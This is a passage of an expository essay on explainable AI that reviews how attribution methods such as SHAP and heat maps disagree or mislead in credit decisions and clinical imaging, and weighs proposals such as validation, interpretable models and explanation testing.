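Krishna's team applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets: criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods' explanations differed more for the loan applicants, who had 20 features, than for the defendants, who had seven. They differed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regressions. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

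These results do not show how many of the explanations were wrong. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong because, as the theorems about them show, they measure different things. Lenders are also unlikely to use some of the six methods, such as plain gradients.

In a separate survey, the team showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. In a third of the responses, participants said that one method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make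 up the paper's figure of 86% for practitioners who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that explanation methods agree more. A lender could then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement alone wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful to the model.

### Running the same method again

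A lender that settles on SHAP can still get different explanations for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. One run of SHAP ranked the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. A second run for the same model and applicant instead ranked savings, the state of the checking account and credit history highest.

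The software had compared the applicant with a random sample of 100 other people, the number the official SHAP tutorials commonly use, and the second run drew a different sample. Hwang and colleagues repeated the exercise with several types of model on four datasets, two of them about credit. They ran SHAP with five different samples, and separately retrained the models with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new sample did on small datasets, but less on large ones. A simple measure of the distance between two sets of scores often made them look stable even when the top features had changed.

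Lenders can avoid much of this by using larger samples or by fixing the sample, much as the sepsis software fixes its random draws. Larger samples take more computing. Producing explanations for 9,000 people with a sample of 100 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. If the sample is fixed, the reasons might all rest on an unrepresentative one. Hwang's team found a similar problem when they replaced the random sample with a small set of typical cases. The results varied less, but could be far from those based on the full training data.

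*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared feature rankings across models trained on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. If the same holds for individual applicants, the first reason on a notice will usually be more stable than the fourth.

There are two ways to calculate the share of a group of related features: adding up their Shapley values, or treating them as one feature from the start. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that these do not generally give the same answer. Suppose a model deducts 60 points only if an applicant has all three of late payments on bank cards, late payments on store cards and high card use, and the applicant is compared with somebody who has none of these. Each feature gets 20 points, so late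 payments total 40 and card use 20. If the lender instead treats all late payments as one feature, late payments and card use get 30 each. Late payments are the main reason in the first calculation but tie with card use in the second. The total is 60 both times, so checking that the points add up would not show which calculation to use.

The law may help show which differences matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the purposes of adverse action notices, one of which is to prevent discrimination, affect what counts as an accurate reason. In Blattner's study, the reasons and the suggested changes overlapped little, which suggests that exposing discrimination and guiding the applicant may well require different reasons.

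### When the lender has an interest in the answer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the freedom to choose among explanations is dangerous when the people giving and receiving them want different things. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the explanation to be right. But a bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

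Without lying, the bank could choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and defend each choice as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with small public datasets. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the two models' predictions differently even where they agreed. In the German credit data, for each applicant the researchers found more than 100 different statements of what would have changed the result. Fewer than half of the statements that were true of a model made of decision trees were also true of a logistic regression.

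Bordt and colleagues believe that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. If they are right, a bank can choose among many defensible explanations, and nobody can show that it should have chosen another. The applicant can't tell whether the bank chose its explanation because it was the most informative or the most convenient. Researchers have also produced misleading explanations that made biased models look acceptable.

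An examiner with access to the model could do better, but Bordt and colleagues say such an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner could design a test without the bank's input, running the model on applicants they chose and comparing the results for different groups.

This is good advice for finding discrimination, but examiners still need to check the explanations, because US law regulates the notice as well as the decision and requires the stated reasons to be accurate. Lenders also have less freedom than the argument suggests, because a notice that names a factor the model never used is wrong, even if several other explanations are defensible. Regulators could narrow the choice further by fixing the method and the reference group in advance. Their choice might be somewhat arbitrary, and lenders could still choose the model,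 but they could no longer pick the method and reference group that suited them.

Bordt and colleagues show that applicants would have no way of knowing if lenders chose explanations for their own convenience, but they don't show that lenders do this. The CFPB's examiners found auto lenders who had not validated the reasons they gave, but that could just as easily be carelessness.

### Why a loan refusal is easier to check than a heat map

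Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as a mostly cooperative setting because companies and doctors both want the software to help patients. It may be less cooperative than they suggest, since companies also want to sell their products. Even if lenders have a stronger motive to mislead, their explanations are easier to test.

Credit features have names and are far fewer than the pixels in a scan. If an explanation lists late payments, the meaning is clear, whereas a red patch on a lung could refer to a shadow, an edge or the texture of the image. Methods may also agree more when they score larger units. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. This comparison is only suggestive because the methods also differed.

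Lenders can also use a simpler model, often without losing much accuracy. On the German credit data, Krishna's logistic regression was right about 74% of applicants, and the best of the three more complex models about 75%. The gap was wider in Blattner's larger study, where the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the best complex model 0.871. There are also options in between. Companies in that study built six models. One used only 20 features and was designed to be easy to interpret, and in another, most features could each push the risk in only one direction. Blattner and colleagues do not say which model got which result, but the lowest AUC of the six was 0.844, so both did at least that well.

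Zest AI, which sells machine learning models to lenders, argues that choosing an interpretable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy, and that less accurate models lead to bad loans or shut out people who would have repaid. Whether a loss of 0.03 in AUC is significant depends on the lender's business and on how much one values clear reasons. Zest AI is right that a simple model doesn't solve every problem, since even the good tools in Blattner's study disagreed about the logistic regression.

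The biggest advantage credit models have over medical scans is that a lender can change an entry and score the application again. An application with lower card use is usually still believable if the lender changes related features together, whereas a scan with a patch removed may not look like a real scan. Zest AI describes a version of this test that replaces all the values behind a reason with those of approved borrowers, much like the check FinRegLab suggests.

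The test would work equally well if a lender asked a language model to choose the reasons or write the letter, because it doesn't depend on where a reason came from. If the letter gives low income as a reason and raising the income doesn't change the score, the reason is probably wrong. The lender should change the factor in the direction the letter implies, because even a well-written letter can name the right factor but get the direction wrong.

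## Experiments with clinicians who see heat maps

Heat maps have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice from an AI. Explanations sometimes raise clinicians' accuracy by a few percentage points. In some experiments, though, they seem to do this by making clinicians more willing to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is right. Very few studies have tested whether clinicians do better with faithful explanations than with unfaithful ones.

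American and European rules on oversight assume that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation is better able to catch a mistake. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), an experiment with X-rays of the arm, gave participants saliency maps so that they could check whether the AI's result came from the appropriate part of the image. A map can help them catch a mistake this way only if it is faithful and the reader notices that it looks wrong, understands why, and overrules the AI.

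### A biased AI with revealing heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested this in a study that the medical journal JAMA published in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one of these.

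Each clinician saw nine vignettes, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the first two came without AI, the next six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

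AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US government health agency, reports that the predictions were systematically biased in three of the six AI vignettes. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers had built the bias in, so they knew these odd-looking maps reflected a real flaw.

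The table shows the results, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* and by The Hospitalist.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73% | |
| Standard model, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

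The biased model worsened clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model improved them. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the obviously irrelevant maps and stop relying on the AI. Instead, the maps had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.2 points more accurate than those who didn't, but AuntMinnie reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, therefore includes zero. If the interval is centred on 2.2, it also extends to at least 4.4. The maps may have had no effect or even done slight harm, but they may also have recovered four or more of the 11 points lost. The study gives no good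 evidence that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased AI, and it makes full protection very unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible.

The comparison with the baseline is a little less secure than the comparison between the two groups, because everyone did the vignettes without AI first, and practice or tiredness could have affected the later answers. These effects can't explain the difference between clinicians with and without maps, because the team assigned clinicians to the two groups at random.

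Few participants acted on the maps, perhaps because two thirds of them did not know that an AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients. A clinician who doesn't expect such bias may take a bright patch over the spine for a technical quirk. In Adebayo's experiment with planted shortcuts, maps also gave little help to people who had not been warned about the problem. Training might help, and radiologists might do better than the hospital clinicians in this study, who were also younger than average.

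### When agreeing with the AI counts as being right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found a more encouraging result. They gave 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based. The team could analyze six of the eight cases. With arrows, accuracy rose by 5.7 points among the other doctors and 3.4 points among the radiologists. The radiologists' gain was not statistically significant.

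However, all the advice was correct, and the team counted an answer as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. A doctor who accepted every suggestion without opening an image would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease for themselves, or they may only have made the advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case, and say researchers still need to study what happens when the advice is wrong. The arrows also came from a radiologist, so the experiment could not test the effect of explanations that misrepresent a model.

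In another experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays alongside advice that was wrong in two cases. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant area, which is a local explanation because it concerns that image. Others saw a typical image of the suggested disease, which is a global explanation because it illustrates how the AI recognises that disease in general. Radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI.

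| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical image of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians clearly did better with the boxes when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference was too small to be reliable, partly because there were few such cases. The physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was correct. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI's reported confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high.

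Compared with typical images, boxes gain 7.5 points when the AI is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong, so on these figures they would give better results overall for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But when the advice was wrong, physicians got about three quarters of the cases wrong with either kind of explanation. An explanation can therefore be useful on average without protecting physicians from wrong advice. Nobody in this experiment saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

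### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at what happens when the explanation and the diagnosis differ in quality. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with the help of an AI's suggestions: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

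| | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation medically good | Convinces people of the right answer | Misleads people into agreeing |
| Explanation medically poor | Confuses people and lowers accuracy | Helps people spot the error |

A better-looking explanation is therefore not always safer. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia, and the map highlights a shadow that could be pneumonia. The map may be perfectly faithful, because the network did misread that shadow, but it will make the wrong diagnosis more believable. Making maps more faithful wouldn't remove this danger.

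Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four displays. The way the system wrote its text may explain this. Kayser and colleagues trained it on sentences from radiologists' reports and had it write about whatever finding the AI had predicted. When the prediction was wrong, the system produced something like a radiologist's argument for the wrong diagnosis. The heat map came from the classifier and could highlight an area that didn't match the text, which would give the clinician a reason to look again.

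The radiologists rated the explanations for medical correctness, which Kayser's team distinguishes from faithfulness. The experiment therefore shows how an explanation's content can mislead people, but not whether faithful explanations mislead them less.

### How much a heat map adds to the AI

Trials of AI-supported screening compare doctors who use a tool with doctors who don't, and the Lung-CAD study similarly compared doctors' readings of X-rays with and without the software. Such studies can show that a tool is worth using, and a large trial with real patients is much better evidence of this than any vignette study. But they test the whole tool, so they can't show whether its boxes or heat maps contributed anything. To measure that, researchers must give some doctors the AI's prediction without the explanation.

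Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, review 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging and describe one that measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the AI's prediction. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation were changes for the worse. The prediction alone accounted for more than five of the six percentage points gained, which a comparison of only the first and last stages would not have shown.

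The review's totals have this problem. It reports that explanations had a positive effect on clinical decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this, and gives the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. The 23 therefore include at least one study in which nearly all the benefit came from the AI's prediction.

Some studies that separate the effect of explanations from that of the AI's predictions do find that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI alone and 82.7% with an AI that explained its predictions. The average increase was statistically significant, but explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and made no difference to the other 22.

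*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* studied suspicious findings in the breast. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 2.8% when they saw a heat map together with the AI's level of certainty, but the heat map alone didn't help. The radiologists found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking at the lesion itself. The network may well have relied on the border, in which case the map was faithful but not much use. The study had four participants, according to Ud Din and colleagues, so the result needs repeating.

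More detailed AI displays can also reduce accuracy. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, which the review rates among the most rigorous, accuracy was lower with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest AI display. The clinicians also found the more detailed displays harder to understand.

### Wrong advice in larger studies and reviews

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms, with varying amounts of explanation. According to the 2026 review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. As in the experiments with arrows and boxes, people had designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test the quality of any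 attribution method. The result suggests that faulty maps are not the only reason explanations fail to keep doctors from following incorrect suggestions.

Of the 51 studies in the review, only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The displays in the two studies that found a benefit forced doctors to compare possibilities. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. These two studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

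*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025) is one of the studies that found harm. Its introduction describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations make people trust an AI more than they should. The ten clinicians in the study agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even when its answers were deliberately wrong. This figure is worrying, but on its own it doesn't show that the explanations were responsible, because the clinicians might have agreed just as often without them.

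*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that also covers software outside imaging, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight. Ud Din and colleagues could not combine their 51 studies statistically because the tasks, explanations and measures differed too much. About two thirds of those studies had 10 or fewer clinicians, and they judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

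They see more promise in explanations based on examples than in heat maps. Their strongest evidence is a well-designed experiment with 118 people, in which altered images that would have changed the AI's answer scored higher than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the experiment is weak evidence about clinicians, and it doesn't show that doctors would catch more errors.

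### What clinicians look at and what they say

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether 19 intensive care physicians would study an explanation more closely when the advice looked dangerous. In a simulated hospital room, the physicians chose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin with sepsis. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, some of them unsafe, beside four kinds of explanation, none of which was a heat map.

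The physicians paid more attention to the AI screen when its advice was unsafe. Their eyes settled on it an average of 962 times, compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. The physicians apparently used their own knowledge to recognise a strange dose, with little help from the explanations.

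The physicians had not necessarily paid more attention to the explanations they later called useful, which is a problem for the many studies that rely on opinions. In the imaging review, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024) found the same in four of seven imaging studies. More trust is harmful when the AI is wrong, so these figures can't show whether patients would be safer. A more useful result would be for trust to fall when the advice is wrong, and the 2026 review of 13 performance studies mentions two studies in which this happened.

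Clinicians' comments can still show why a map fails to help. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they saw. One said that the map showed where the AI was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another said that it focused more on the most obvious anatomy than on the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

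Some people misunderstand what kind of explanation they are seeing. Clinical geneticists tried software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and it showed them saliency maps and a separate measure of how relevant each region of the face was. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports that they used the terms for these two explanations interchangeably. The maps could still be helpful. For a patient with Noonan syndrome, which typically makes the eyes slant downwards, the map highlighted the eyes, and the clinicians who saw explanations improved more than those who saw only the AI's prediction.

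Explanations may also help clinicians catch some errors but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the software derived the cancer's stage from them.

### From vignettes to real patients

In most of these experiments, participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They also received far more bad advice than a good product should give. Half of the AI vignettes in the JAMA study used biased models, and the AI in Kayser's experiment was wrong 30% of the time. Doctors who see an error only once a month may be less alert than people who see several in an hour. Real work is also more hurried, and an editorial accompanying the JAMA study warned that time pressure would probably compound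 errors from automation bias. But doctors in a hospital can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and they can learn over time where a particular product fails.

There is little evidence from clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received AI results with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but according to their review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. If they ignored the AI, the maps could not have helped or misled them.

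### Testing whether faithfulness matters

Most of these studies compare displays with and without an explanation, or one kind of explanation with another. To find out whether faithfulness matters, researchers could give two groups the same AI predictions but show one group the real heat maps and the other convincing fakes. If both groups did equally well, any benefit would have to come from something other than the map's connection to the model, such as people looking at the image for longer.

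*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used a design of this kind for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers made faulty explanations by shuffling the contributions of different features, and showed them to clinicians without saying they were faulty. But they did this for only 10 cases, and experts removed any shuffled item that could have been medically plausible, so a clinician could reject the faulty explanations using medical knowledge alone. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful would be a harder and more important test.

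### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

If doctors struggle to reject wrong advice, software could avoid showing it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The cases again involved acute respiratory failure, but the clinicians saw no heat maps. They had to choose treatments, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. For the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, their treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw its predictions.

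Instead of those predictions, a second group saw a message that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians failed to give necessary treatment more often than they did with no AI. The increase was largest among people who had not used AI in their clinical work. Everyone in the second group had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the disease, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that no treatment was needed. The FDA also counts such failures to act as automation bias.

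Jabbour and colleagues point out that too little treatment may be more dangerous than too much for these patients. Their test was also easier for the software than real use would be, because they used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid all the wrong predictions, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A real product would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so clinicians would still see some wrong ones.

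## Proposals for repairing or replacing explanation requirements

Critics of explanation requirements have proposed four main changes. Regulators could rely on evidence that the software works, insist on models that people can read, require tests of the explanations, or ask for something other than an attribution. The best basis for trusting software that reads scans is evidence that it works. A borrower who was refused credit needs more specific information, such as the data the lender used and a change that would have reversed the decision.

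### Who bears the cost of a false explanation

When a heat map reassures a doctor about a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment, but this harm is still an inference from experiments. In Jabbour's study, a biased AI made clinicians much less accurate whether or not they saw its heat maps, so the wrong predictions probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. The study also put no real patients at risk.

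The doctor may later have to defend the decision. A patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor should have noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the scan, and the doctor could reply that the map was misleading. This risk is also an inference, and the outcome would depend on the country's law.

A borrower who receives a false reason may spend months fixing the wrong thing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives a similar workplace example. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. Finding the money would not change the manager's mind. The tests of credit explanations and the CFPB's examinations did not track what borrowers did next, so they don't show how often borrowers fix the wrong thing.

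A credit agency sent CK, an Austrian woman, a favourable score that apparently contradicted the assessment used to refuse her. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the CJEU did not settle what kind of explanation she could demand until 2025.

Regulators and journalists can also mistake an explanation for evidence of how a model works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a disputed case involving COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether people will be arrested again. The formula is secret, so the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. That model gave weight to race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did the same.

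Rudin objects that an imitation can reproduce a program's scores while using features that the program ignores. COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear imitation can't capture a curved effect of age and may attribute the part it misses to race, because age and race are correlated in the data. Rudin shows only that the linear analysis could not settle whether COMPAS uses race. The same kind of error could also make a biased program look fair.

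### Relying on validation

One proposal is to ask only whether software works, not why it produced a result. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls this the Validation View, under which doctors may use a device's output if the device has passed the kind of tests that drugs and other devices must pass. Holm quotes Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who in 2021 called for "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different populations. They wanted proof that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately harmed.

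Medicine already largely works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

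*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) adds that many doctors know little about the trials behind an approved drug and reasonably trust the FDA to have checked them. It argues that explaining a black box gives users only "ersatz understanding", a false sense of understanding it better. It also warns that requiring models to be explainable enough could exclude some of the most accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data.

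Babic and colleagues still want the rules to change. Most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) procedure, usually without a clinical trial, and they want more trials, at least for some of the riskier devices. They also want regulators to look at how a device performs in the hands of its intended users. A trial with those users could also catch a display that misleads doctors.

Validation has an obvious weakness, which is that it describes averages. If a device is right in 90% of cases, the doctor still doesn't know whether today's patient is one of the other 10%. Explanations are supposed to help with this, and sometimes they may. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Senoner and coauthors in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black-box AI alone, and were more likely to overrule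 the AI when it was wrong. But other experiments have found no such protection, and some have found harm, so a regulator should accept a heat map as a safeguard only if a trial of that product shows the benefit.

Hospitals may also use a device for a task for which nobody has validated it. In a well-known example, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. Supporters of validation rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the network for that decision. But someone has to realise that the two tasks differ, and the problem is much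 easier to spot in a model that visibly subtracts points from the risk score for asthma.

Validation is also difficult in practice when medical experts disagree on the correct answer, because it needs correct answers to compare the software with. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, notes that experts sometimes disagree and lists this as an argument against explanations, but it is at least as much of a problem for validation.

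Holm argues that validation is not enough when a doctor and patient make a decision together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Telling her that the system is usually right isn't enough, because she has to weigh the operation against other treatments in light of what matters to her, and her doctor can't say why the AI recommended it.

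The woman clearly needs reasons, but it is less clear that she needs the model's reasons. Clinical studies could show her how long women like her live after each treatment, but a list of the features that raised the score for surgery would not. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes the related criticism that work on explainable medical AI has neglected justification. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for other decisions, and thinks it would be premature to rule out the better explanation methods on which the argument depends.

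Hatherley and colleagues instead defend explanations by comparing software with doctors. Doctors often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and people rely on those explanations anyway, so it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard. However, a patient can ask a doctor follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a heat map. Software can also repeat the same misleading explanation in thousands of hospitals.

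Others think that AI used in high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate, a view that *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses as a "political response" to the critics. This argument does not depend on whether explanations improve diagnoses, so no trial could refute it. But it would be odd to think that a false explanation makes a decision legitimate, so people who hold this view have a strong reason to care about faithfulness.

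### Using models that people can read

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when.

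This is a strong argument against imitations, such as LIME's simple models, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a black box. In the invented loan example, the lender could say that the applicant would have passed if their card use had been 44% or lower and everything else had stayed the same. That statement is exactly true even though it leaves out most of the model.

Her other objection is that even an accurate explanation may give too little information. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used that part to reach its answer.

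Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. She says that simple and complex methods often do about equally well when data come in tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team made bigger gains by correcting problems in the data that they found by reading the models.

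Rudin also gives the example of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information to predict rearrests. She says a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts them equally well. If staff enter 1% of the items wrongly and the errors are independent, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their COMPAS file. A defendant could check every entry used by the three-rule model. Rudin points out that companies have little reason to offer such models, because it is hard to charge for a formula that anyone can copy.

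The credit data support Rudin less well. In Blattner's study, the best complex model had a higher AUC than the logistic regression (0.87 against 0.82). But the complex model also used many more features, so the gap is not due only to the difference in readability, and a company's model with only 20 features closed at least part of it. Rudin could also reply that the team compared models on fixed data, without the rounds of correction that helped her in New York.

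Readable models are much harder to make for scans, because no one could interpret a list of weights for individual pixels. One approach is the prototype network, which compares an image, or parts of it, with typical examples learned in training and bases its answer on the similarities. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in medical imaging, reports that the models in several studies matched black boxes on the studies' own benchmarks, but with more complicated designs and training. Of the 22 studies that classified images, 17 offered explanations based on parts of images or on similar cases. Only 9 of the 52 core studies of other tasks did, and none of the 27 studies of segmentation (outlining structures in a scan).

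A doctor using a prototype network can see which example it matched to the scan, but not necessarily why it treated the two as similar, because that comparison also relies on learned numbers. Explanations built into models that read scans therefore still need testing, and the survey calls for faithfulness tests and studies with readers.

Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations for most medical AI but make an exception for decisions about fairness. For software that uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people should know the rules in advance. The same reasoning fits credit fairly well, because lenders also apply rules to people competing for something valuable. However, a lender that predicts badly can lose money and refuse people who would have repaid.

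### Testing explanations before anyone relies on them

If companies continue to display explanations, regulators could require them to test the explanations first. Lago and colleagues at the FDA propose reporting the results on a scorecard. The first half describes the explanation, including the method, the software version, the intended users and task, and cases where the method fails. The second half gives measurements of stability, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. Even the first half would improve on the public summary for Lunit's mammography product, which does not explain how the software makes its heat map.

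The group demonstrated the first three measurements on their synthetic mammograms, in which they knew exactly where each lesion was. They had trained a network on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, which it detected perfectly. They tested it on smaller lesions, 5 mm in radius, so that it would make some mistakes.

The researchers compared two kinds of heat map. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output changes. Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in the network's feature maps, whether or not that pattern affects the answer. Ablation CAM's maps matched the positions of the lesions much better. The researchers then covered the brightest area of each map and ran the network again. This made the network less accurate when the area came from Ablation CAM but not when it came from Eigen CAM, which suggests that the network had not relied on the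 areas Eigen CAM highlighted.

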